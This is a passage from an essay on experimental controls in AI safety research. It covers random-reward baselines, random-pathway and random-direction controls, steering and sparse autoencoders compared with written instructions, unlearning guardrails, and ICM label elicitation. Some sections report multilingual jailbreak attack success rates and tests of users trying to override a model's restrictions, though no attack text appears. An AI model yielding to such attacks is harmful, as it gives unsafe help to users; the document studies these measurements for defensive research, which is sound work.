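Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the same idea by changing the algorithm. Two algorithms without this kind of bias, RLoo and REBEL, left the model's score flat under random rewards and raised it under correct ones. GRPO's random-reward runs raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO still favoured whichever choice had been more likely at the start. This is good evidence that the dummy was not inert. A single dummy run can also mislead, because another seed might have moved the score the other way.

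Favouring old habits helps only if the habits lead to correct answers, and researchers disagree about why Qwen's did. Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a newer set. The team then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised, and only correct rewards gave a steady improvement.

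Memorisation would also fit a result in *Spurious Rewards*. On AIME 2024, training with coin-flip rewards raised scores by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards raised them by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data cutoff, most of the gain from spurious rewards disappeared. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers that seem to retrieve stored answers after such training. However, its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so they assume much of what they are meant to show.

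In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that random rewards work wherever a model is already good at a task, whether or not the test has leaked. They measure how good a model is at a task by how often at least one of several attempts is correct. Their evidence includes Operation, a set of logic problems that neither of their models could complete from a partial prompt.

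| % correct | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH reasoning tasks | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |

The gains on Operation suggest that memorisation isn't the only cause. They also weaken the evidence from the arithmetic experiment, because long calculations with random numbers are both free of leaks and less familiar to Qwen. But the fit between model and task doesn't explain everything either, since Qwen gained 8.7 points from random rewards on SynLogic, where its fit was poor. On Operation, Llama gained 8.4 points when rewarded only for using the right format, about the same as the 8.8 it gained from random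 rewards, so it may mostly have learned to present its answers properly.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both clipping and memorisation as explanations. They derive a limit on how much signal clipping can add and conclude that this signal is too small to teach the model anything. They argue that clipping makes the model more confident, but that confidence alone does not make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which conflicts with the other studies' results for Llama. Their experiments included models distilled from stronger ones, which may explain some of the disagreement.

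These explanations are mostly compatible. A poor template lowered the starting score, a biased algorithm strengthened existing behaviors, and on some tests those behaviors included recalling or solving familiar problems. How much each contributed is still unclear and probably varies by model. This uncertainty matters less for deciding what deserves credit, because under every explanation most of Qwen's headline gain on MATH-500 did not depend on correct rewards.

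### Random pathways in a safety study

Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages such as Bengali and Swahili than in English. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for "safety pathways", which are linked neurons in neighbouring layers that become active together when a model refuses. They trained only the parameters in those pathways, less than 1% of the model, on harmful requests paired with safe answers in several languages. For the dummy version, they trained an equal number of randomly chosen pathways.

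The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how much of the improvement the random pathways achieved.

| Model and test | Before training | Random pathways | Chosen pathways | Share from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 7.8% | 3.7% | 0.2% | 54% |
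| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 14.4% | 6.9% | 1.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 20.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 96% |

The chosen pathways did better in all six comparisons, so here the dummy supports the method. On Qwen and MultiJail, choosing the right pathways seems to account for nearly all of the improvement. (Another table in the paper gives a starting rate of 15.2% for that case, so the share is uncertain, but the gap of almost 19 points between random and chosen pathways does not depend on it.)

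On Llama, the safety examples produced most of the improvement, whichever parameters were trained. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model reached 0.7% on AdvBench-x, slightly better than training only the chosen pathways. A developer using Llama would therefore get little safety benefit from searching for pathways, though training so few parameters may help preserve the model's other abilities.

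Miao and colleagues also compared suppressing the chosen pathways with suppressing random ones. On Llama, suppressing the chosen pathways raised the attack success rate on AdvBench-x from 31.4% to 60.3%, while suppressing random ones raised it only to 34.3%. The chosen pathways evidently matter for the refusals Llama already makes. But training random pathways taught Llama almost as much as training the chosen ones, so finding the parts of a model that produce a behaviour does not establish that those are the parts to train.

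### Random directions and random features

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by shifting its internal activations in a chosen direction while it runs. To find a direction for refusal, researchers often subtract the average activation on requests the model should answer from the average on requests it should refuse. The obvious dummy version is a random direction of the same length. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, included an ablation that used a random plane instead. Five of six models showed little or no effect, and the outputs that did change were often incoherent.

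Comparing the method with a random direction of the same size rules out the possibility that any disturbance that large produces refusals, but it is an easy test to pass. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction, with a typical cosine similarity of only 0.016. A stricter test uses a dummy that keeps everything about the method except the specific feature claimed to make it work.

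*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) claims that steering works better with examples from the model's own training data. It scores each steering direction from 0 to 1 by how many responses the direction could flip between refusing and complying. On Tülu-3-8B, safety examples from the CoCoNot dataset scored 0.924 if they were in the model's training data and 0.928 if its developers had left them out. The left-out examples are a good dummy because they share the dataset's style and subject. Examples from two other training datasets scored 0.956 and 0.990, but these also scored well on a Llama model not known to have been trained on them. The quality of the examples explains these results better than whether the model had seen them.

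Bodin and colleagues also tried to identify likely training examples when the real list is unavailable. For Tülu, directions built from the top-ranked examples did about as well as those from random subsets of the same size, and for Llama they did worse.

Similar caution applies to sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into a large set of features, which researchers hope correspond to concepts such as deception. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained versions that used random values to fix or constrain either the features' directions or the input patterns that activate them.

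| Score | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

High scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real concepts. However, each baseline left part of the network free to learn, so some may have learned real features. The most successful version let every direction move up to 37 degrees from its random start, which is a lot of freedom in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A separate experiment avoids this problem by using artificial data with known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance.

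### Dummies for a safety prompt and a critic

A dummy for a safety prompt should have the same length and position as the real prompt but irrelevant content, such as instructions for formatting dates. Comparing the two rules out gains that come from having a long text before the request or from replacing a default prompt. Default prompts are easy to overlook. Qwen2.5-Math's software, for example, inserts its default system prompt whenever the researcher supplies none, so an arm labelled "no prompt" may have one.

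In the invented laboratory, a safety prompt reduced harmful answers from 40% to 12%. If an irrelevant prompt reduced them to 33%, the safety content would account for 21 of the 28 points. The laboratory should average over several irrelevant prompts, since one may happen to lower the rate unusually far. It should also check that the model still completes harmless tasks, because an irrelevant prompt might confuse the model and reduce harmful answers only by reducing useful answers in general.

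Ordinary English is usually a better dummy than lorem ipsum, which removes the grammar and the tone of instruction along with the safety content. But an ordinary English dummy about dates, for example, cannot show which part of the safety content matters. Using a general request to be careful as the dummy could test whether the specific rules add anything.

For a critic, the dummy is a second call with a neutral instruction, such as "Reread your answer and write a final version." It should receive the same conversation and the same length limit as the critic. Comparing the two rules out gains from a second attempt or from tidying an answer the grader could not read. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the critic's written rules, because a model that rereads a dangerous answer may notice the danger without them. A stricter dummy would give the model a real critique of a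 different answer, which keeps the critical tone and length but removes the relevant advice.

### When the dummy works as well as the method

If the dummy matches the method, the experiment does not show that the supposed ingredient was necessary for the gain on that model and test. The ingredient may still help elsewhere. For example, correct and random rewards both raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, but on SynLogic, Qwen2.5-7B reached 42.6% with correct rewards and 10.2% with random ones. Even on MATH-500, the two kinds of reward may have worked differently. Shao and colleagues found that with correct rewards, the model's use of code rose and then fell as it got better at reasoning in words.

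A dummy can also match the method's result for a different reason. Suppose a critic removes harmful details because its rules forbid them, while a neutral second call removes them because the model shortens its answers. Both might lower the harmful-answer rate from 12% to 6%, which would suggest that the critic's rules add nothing. But the critic might still be the only one that works on requests where a short answer is just as dangerous as a long one. Testing both versions on such requests and measuring how much useful information each deletes would reveal the difference.

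## Direct comparisons between safety methods and a written instruction

A dummy control shows whether a method's special ingredient matters, but a method can pass that test and still not be worth using. If asking for the behaviour in a sentence or two of the system prompt works just as well, developers have little reason to build anything more complicated. To test this, researchers need a prompt-only arm, in which the model gets a written instruction and nothing else.

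Some papers don't compare their method with a written instruction. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, made Llama-3-8B more likely to show five behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction). The only prompting baseline in their results table is "You are a helpful assistant", which mentions none of the behaviours. Compared with that prompt, their method raised sycophancy from 2% to 34% and corrigibility from 88% to 98%, on 50 questions each. They tuned four settings of their method for each behaviour. The method also beat fine-tuning, but a sentence asking for the behaviour might have worked as well as either.

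### Steering and sparse autoencoders

Their method is a form of activation steering, which adds a fixed direction w to the activation h (the list of numbers with which a layer represents a token):

h′ = h + αw

The strength α controls how much the direction w affects the model. Steering has no effect when α is too low and makes the model write gibberish when it is too high. Researchers usually find w by subtracting one average activation from another, a method called difference-in-means. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer can switch it on and off.

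Sparse autoencoders supply directions without labelled examples. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets weak features to zero, and each row of W_dec is one feature's direction. Researchers usually label a feature by showing a language model the texts where the feature is most active and asking what those texts have in common, for example the Golden Gate Bridge. They can then steer towards that concept by strengthening the feature.

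### AxBench

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared a dozen ways of making a model work a given concept into its answers. They used two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. A typical concept might be code that contains syntax errors. The model had to answer an ordinary request while including the concept, and a judge model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

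score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero for any quality gets 0, so steering can't score well by forcing the concept into ruined text. Safety studies often lack this protection. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) observes that most of them measure only harmfulness and refusals.

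For the prompt-only arm, Wu, Arora and colleagues had another language model write an instruction for each concept, then placed it before the request. They compared this with other methods, including LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters; LoReFT, which trains a small adjustment to the activations at several layers; and ReFT-r1, their own proposal, which learns a single steering direction from examples.

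| Average steering score (0 to 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

The autoencoder averaged about 0.17, equivalent to scoring 1.5 on one answer in nine and zero on the rest. LoReFT matched the written instruction on the smaller model, but no method scored close to the instruction on the larger one.

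Tuning can't explain why the instructions outperformed steering, because it favoured steering. For each concept, Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on five requests and tested it on five others. They used only one instruction per concept, with no strength to adjust. AxBench is limited as evidence about safety mainly because most of its concepts are topics or features of style. It measures control over what a model writes, which many safety uses of steering require, but which isn't the same as making a model safer.

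### A weak component on the critics' side

The autoencoder score depends on the feature labels as well as the autoencoder. If a label is wrong, steering with that feature pushes the model towards the wrong concept. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features labelled by language models. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels account for at least part of the low score. For the smaller Gemma model, they also had to use autoencoders trained on the version without instruction training, because none existed for the instruction-trained version they tested.

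They tried to choose better features by taking the one that best detected each concept in their training examples, but the average fell slightly, to 0.157. One explanation, from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, is that the features that respond to a concept are rarely the ones that make a model write about it. One feature they examined was active on the word "primary". When they strengthened it, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word.

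Arad and colleagues therefore gave each feature an output score. They strengthened the feature while the model processed a neutral phrase and measured how much more likely the words associated with that feature became. They then re-ran the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with high output scores.

| Autoencoder score on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
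| Re-run with every feature | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Re-run with high-scoring features only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but part of the gain came from repeating the test, before they had selected any features. At layer 31, repeating the test accounts for three-quarters of the gain. They suggest that the scores may have changed because of different requests or an unstable judge. The last row also leaves out the concepts whose features scored badly, while the other methods' published averages include every concept.

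Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their paper a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the automatic labels for the autoencoder's features with tags people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For example, a feature that was active mostly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B. The autoencoder did about as well in several forums as LoRA had done in AxBench, but the written instruction still did better.

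The rebuttal involved a fair amount of tuning of its own:

- Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength for each feature from 20 values, using more test requests than AxBench had. They believe AxBench used one strength for every feature, but Wu, Arora and colleagues write that they chose it separately for each concept, so this is a smaller difference than it seems.
- They adjusted the labelling procedure by hand over several rounds, looking at results from layer 32 and seven of the forums. Two of its settings strongly affected the outcome. Layer 17 and the other four forums played no part in the tuning, which makes those results more trustworthy.
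- They did not tune the written instruction.

The match with LoRA is also less impressive than it sounds. LoRA scored only 0.59 on this model, compared with 1.07 for the instruction, and Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on their new, simpler labels. The instruction's score rose on those labels too, so LoRA's might have as well.

Both rebuttals also test something slightly different from AxBench. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well each method can produce it, while the rebuttals start with the features and keep those that look promising. Finding 50 features that steer well is good evidence that autoencoders learn something real, but it doesn't show that a developer who needs the model to stop giving drug doses will find a feature that works for that.

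Still, the rebuttals show that the critics made the same kind of mistake they were exposing. AxBench tested autoencoders with a poor set of labels, which partly caused their low score. Its finding that autoencoders steer worse than difference-in-means is therefore no longer reliable, but a written instruction still beats them, since even their improved scores are far below the instruction's 1.07.

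### A wider set of tasks

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) extended the comparison to tasks closer to practical use. It tested three models with either a written instruction or one of several kinds of steering. The table shows the instruction's result, followed by the best steering result.

| % success, instruction / best steering | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
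| Obeying a rule about the answer's form | 95.6 / 39.3 | 90.9 / 28.0 | 89.9 / 34.0 |
| Using a tool correctly after a follow-up | 24.5 / 18.3 | 20.8 / 4.0 | 45.3 / 26.5 |
| Completing long conversations with tools | 9.5 / 10.5 | 4.7 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Solving MATH-500 problems | 79.3 / 84.3 | 52.1 / 51.8 | 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Telling safe actions from unsafe ones | 46.9 / 48.3 | 51.1 / 46.1 | 48.9 / 51.1 |

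The rules about form were simple, such as writing in lower case or leaving out commas. Steering never got a model to end its answer with the fixed sentence "Hope this helps!", which a written instruction can include word for word.

Steering's wins are much less secure than its losses. Each cell of the table reports the best of five or six steering methods, chosen after seeing the results. In the long conversations, steering leads by one success in 600 attempts on Gemma and by 14 in 600 on Llama. The 95% interval for the Llama lead is about −0.3 to 5.0 percentage points, treating the two arms as independent samples.

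The safety task is the most relevant here but the least informative. A model had to judge whether an agent's next action was safe, so random guessing would be right half the time. No result in that row is much better than chance, and most are worse. Steering leads on two of the three models, but this shows little about its value for safety because neither approach produced a usable classifier.

Without help, Qwen scored 81.4% in mathematics and Gemma scored 50.4%, and the instruction lowered both scores. Telling a model to reason well doesn't give it an ability it lacks, so an instruction is easy to beat on such a task.

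### Steering on top of an instruction

RealControlBench compares steering with an instruction but never combines them, so it can't show whether steering would help a model that already has an instruction. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tested steering alone, an instruction alone, both together, and neither. They found that an instruction changes a model's activations a lot at some tokens and very little at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. Their method learns how strongly to steer at each token by imitating a model that has the instruction.

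The table shows how often four models followed instructions about format, using the version of the method that steers a single layer.

| % of format instructions followed | Neither | Steering only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 93.1 |

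Steering alone did worse than the instruction on three of the four models, but adding it to the instruction improved every model by 7 to 24 points. Gemma-2-9B gained the least, but adding steering still halved its failures. A paper that reported only the middle two columns would have made steering look pointless for most of these models.

The combination made the answers less coherent, by six points out of 100 on Mistral and by very little on Gemma-2-9B. The steering also depends on the instruction, because Heyman and Vandeputte trained it on answers the model had written while following the instruction, with the failures discarded. Its gain may therefore come partly from training on good examples, a problem that also affects safety training that includes written rules.

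Newer steering methods have caught up with the instruction on parts of AxBench. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), who include several of AxBench's creators, trained steering methods on pairs of answers with and without the concept. Their best methods beat the instruction on the 2-billion-parameter model, 0.798 to 0.698 at one layer and 0.805 to 0.731 at the other. On a newer model with 27 billion parameters, the instruction was still ahead, 1.547 to 1.269. Heyman and Vandeputte beat the instruction on both sets of concepts they tried, 0.871 to 0.731 on the small Gemma-2 model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one. However, their method made the small model's answers noticeably less relevant to the request.

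But steering improved over those 16 months, while the instruction did not change. The figures of 0.731 and 1.075 are the ones AxBench published in January 2025. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings for each steering method on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the newer ones, but did not search similarly for better instructions. A lead of 0.045 over an instruction that nobody has tried to improve isn't strong evidence that steering has overtaken prompting.

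### An earlier comparison in unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or dangerous expertise, from a trained model, usually by fine-tuning. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning with two simpler options on three benchmarks: telling the model not to use the knowledge, and filtering its inputs or outputs.

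The instruction's results were mixed. On questions about Harry Potter, telling Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never known the books halved its familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. The instruction also cut accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated four-option test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On TOFU, which asks about invented authors, the instruction didn't change the answers. A filter that searched for the authors' names blocked at least 92% of the questions it should have blocked, without blocking any others.

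The third benchmark, WMDP, covers expert knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A good method lowers the values in the first three columns and leaves those in the last column unchanged.

| % correct | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| Written instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |
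| RMU (fine-tuning) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |

Thaker and colleagues conclude that guardrails can achieve results comparable to fine-tuning. This is fair for the filters on TOFU and arguably on WMDP, where the filter beat RMU in chemistry but not in the other two subjects. But it overstates the instruction's performance on WMDP, where the instruction removed less than half as much biology knowledge as RMU and lowered general knowledge by 12 points. They themselves doubt that the instruction would be competitive there.

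Later researchers have used these guardrails as baselines. *GUARD* (2025) proposes an unlearning method and compares it with both prompting and output filtering. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study of how research ideas turn out in practice, reproduces one project's results on WMDP. In that project, an instruction lowered the biology score from 70.9% to 40.3%, but it also lowered the general knowledge score from 61.3% to 41.7% and the conversation quality score from 7.99 to 1.92. The project's own system lowered the biology score to 26.3% and kept the other two scores close to their original levels.

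The winning system consisted of four GPT-4 sessions, each with its own written instructions, so the result is not a defeat for prompting. It beat a single instruction by using better instructions and more model calls, and the comparison can't show which of the two mattered.

Thaker and colleagues' most useful point is about the benchmarks. People who fine-tune a model to unlearn something usually want the knowledge removed from its parameters. An instruction leaves the parameters unchanged, so a benchmark that gives it a good score can't be measuring whether the knowledge is gone. If a prompt ties with fine-tuning on such a benchmark, the tie is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about the method. Thaker and colleagues ask for measures that can distinguish removing knowledge from prompting.

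### Whether a prompt is a fair rival

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions but don't train them to respond to steering. The evidence supports this explanation of why prompts do well. In AxBench, the instruction's score rose by half from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, while the scores for steering barely changed. Thaker and colleagues found that the same Harry Potter instruction worked better on larger Llama models.

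The comparison is still fair for a developer who is deciding how to control a model, because the model can already follow instructions and it would make no sense to ignore that. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this, and describe steering as "controlled damage" that is less useful in production than in research. For a researcher who wants to know whether a direction really represents a concept, a prompt is the wrong comparison. A random direction, or one found by a different method, would be more informative.

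In most of these experiments, the prompt is more likely to be too weak than too strong. AxBench used one automatically written instruction per concept. Thaker and colleagues used the same wording for every model, though they note that tailoring it might have worked better. A method that beats such a prompt might not beat a more carefully written one.

Safety instructions may also be weaker than other kinds. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much 20 system prompts changed the activations of 17 models. Persona prompts noticeably changed about 50% of layers, format prompts 45%, and safety prompts 7%. The result for safety prompts was statistically indistinguishable from the 5% for minimal prompts, such as one that only greets the model as an assistant. They conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them.

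The experiment doesn't really support that conclusion. The 100 test questions were general ones about facts, reasoning and writing. A good safety instruction should not change the answers to such questions, whereas an instruction to talk like a Shakespearean actor should change all of them. A fairer test would use requests that the safety instruction is supposed to affect, and would count harmful answers as well as measure changes in activations.

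### When a tie with a prompt counts against a method

A tie with a written instruction weakens the claim that a safety method makes a model behave better on ordinary requests. The method uses more resources than the instruction without making the model any safer. Anyone can also read the instruction, and a developer can change it in a minute.

A safety method that does worse than a written instruction may still be useful as an addition to it. In the invented laboratory, 18% of answers were harmful with safety training alone, 12% with the safety prompt alone, and 8% with both. The first two results would refute a claim that the training could replace the prompt. The arm with both is needed to test whether the training helps a model that already has the prompt.

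A claim that a method holds up when users try to override it needs its own test, because results from other tests may not carry over. Wu, Yu and colleagues also compared steering with a written instruction for keeping concepts out of a model's answers. On requests that another model had rewritten to draw the concept out, the instruction did better on the 27-billion-parameter model, scoring 1.26 to steering's 1.03. On a separate set of 20 rules, when users tried to make the model ignore its restrictions, steering scored 0.73 and the instruction, placed before the request, scored 0.28.

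Detection is another case. AxBench also tested how well each method could recognise a concept in a passage. The measure was the probability that a passage with the concept would get a higher score than one without it. Difference-in-means reached 0.942 and a language model with a written instruction reached 0.929. That is close to a tie, but difference-in-means needs only a simple calculation on activations the model has already produced, while the instruction needs another model to read the passage. For a developer who wants to monitor millions of conversations, equal accuracy at a fraction of the cost is a good result. (Neither should take too much credit for accuracy, since a classifier that merely counted words reached 0.914.)

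A comparison of the resources used by steering and a long system prompt should count setup as well as use. The prompt takes up computing time on every request. Steering avoids most of that, but somebody has to collect examples, find the steering direction and tune its strength. Which method uses fewer resources overall depends on how many requests the model will handle before the developer wants to change its behaviour.

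Finally, some methods are meant for models that don't follow instructions. A model without instruction training may treat a safety rule as more text to continue, and on TOFU even a chat model ignored the instruction. Beating a prompt on these models is easy and proves little, so the method should be compared with a stronger baseline, such as ordinary fine-tuning or a filter.

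## Studies that take a published safety method apart

A method that beats a written instruction may still contain parts that contribute nothing. To find them, researchers have to take the method apart, which they have done most thoroughly for internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method that trains a model without human labels.

Safety training usually depends on people to judge which of a model's answers are good. That stops working when a task is too hard for people to judge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed having the model label its own training examples.

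### How ICM chooses its labels

Each example is a claim that the model must label true or false, for instance that one response is more helpful and harmless than another. ICM searches for a set of labels D with a high score:

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = Σ log p(label i | example i, all the other labelled examples)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels, or how easily the model could predict each label from the others. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight α normally starts at 50.

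For example, the claims to be labeled might be that honesty is more harmless than lying, that lying is more harmless than honesty, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and that cheating is more harmless than writing correct code. Labels that call honesty and correct code more harmless don't contradict each other, and neither do labels that call lying and cheating more harmless. But a model that has learned what "harmless" means assigns a higher probability to the first set, so that set scores higher.

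There are too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the labelled ones.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, keep the change anyway with probability exp(Δ/T).
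5. Repeat, sometimes revisiting old labels, then fine-tune the model on the result or put the labelled examples in its prompt.

T starts at 10 and shrinks, so ICM becomes less likely to accept changes that lower the score. It accepts a drop of 5 about 61% of the time at the first step and 3% at step 500. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3 base models. In the last column below, the TruthfulQA and GSM8K labels are the correct ones, while the Alpaca labels came from one human annotator per example.

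| % correct on new examples | Zero-shot (no examples or training) | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K (checking mathematics solutions) | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca (choosing the better response) | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

In ablations, removing the check for contradictions made ICM moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, ICM without the check nearly always failed, giving every example the same label. In another test, ICM's labels worked better than labels with as many errors scattered at random, so the model was not simply indifferent to wrong labels.

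Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability was the most important part of the method. However, their baselines did not include a simpler way for the model to label its own examples, which might have produced equally useful labels.

### Rebuilding ICM from cheaper parts

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested several simpler ways in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. One of them, Fabien Roger, had also worked on ICM. They identified five components that might explain its results:

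- examples with random labels, which show the model what the task and its answers look like
- bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the labelled examples for the next
- bootstrapping from only the most confident predictions
- logical consistency
- mutual predictability

They tested simple combinations of the first four. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and a prompt with many correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, for instance, scores were roughly 51% with the zero-shot prompt, about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct labels, so random labels closed nearly 60% of the gap.

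| | Random labels in the prompt | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Within a point of correct labels | Little further gain |
| GSM8K | About 10 points above zero-shot | Needed at least two rounds to help much |
| TruthfulQA | About 13 points above zero-shot | Each round moved closer to correct labels |
| Gender | Worse than zero-shot | One round matched correct labels |

(Gender asks which of two blog posts a man wrote. Wen and colleagues included it because models are much better at this than people.)

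Shrivastava and colleagues also removed contradictions from the model's zero-shot predictions and fine-tuned the model on what was left. This almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. Keeping only confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA in the first round of bootstrapping but made little difference after that.

These results are good evidence that ICM's elaborate search is unnecessary on these datasets. They don't measure what mutual predictability contributes, because Shrivastava and colleagues neither removed it from ICM nor tested it alone. The researchers acknowledge that bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly. Also, when a simpler method already does as well as correct labels, a better method has almost no room to show an advantage.

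The version of ICM that Wen and colleagues used on a commercial model was already closer to these simple methods. To train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, they had the model label all the examples at once, resolved contradictions in favour of the model's most confident prediction, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on some of the labels and had it relabel the rest. This version didn't search one example at a time or use a rule for accepting or rejecting changes. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This result is therefore better evidence for bootstrapping with consistency than for the original search.

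### A stray space and a failed reproduction

The comparison between ICM and the simpler methods is not quite fair because Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a space, which Llama models normally treat as the beginning of the next word. After "The capital of France is", a model would usually continue with "Paris". With a space at the end, it might continue with a number, such as the city's distance from Spain.

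Removing the space improved zero-shot scores slightly and random-label scores more. Shrivastava and colleagues used the prompt without the space for their own methods but copied ICM's scores from the original paper, so some of ICM's apparent weakness may be due to the space in the original prompt.

The prompt also affects how large ICM's original gain looks. On Gender, Wen and colleagues reported about 65% for the zero-shot prompt and 80% for correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%, which leaves 3 points to gain instead of 15. They suspect the prompt format explains part of the difference.

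Re-running ICM with the corrected prompt would have settled the matter, but Shrivastava and colleagues could not get the published code to work properly. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before it had finished a batch of 256 examples. On Gender, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. ICM's creators confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Stopping at the peak would not be fair, because finding it requires correct labels.

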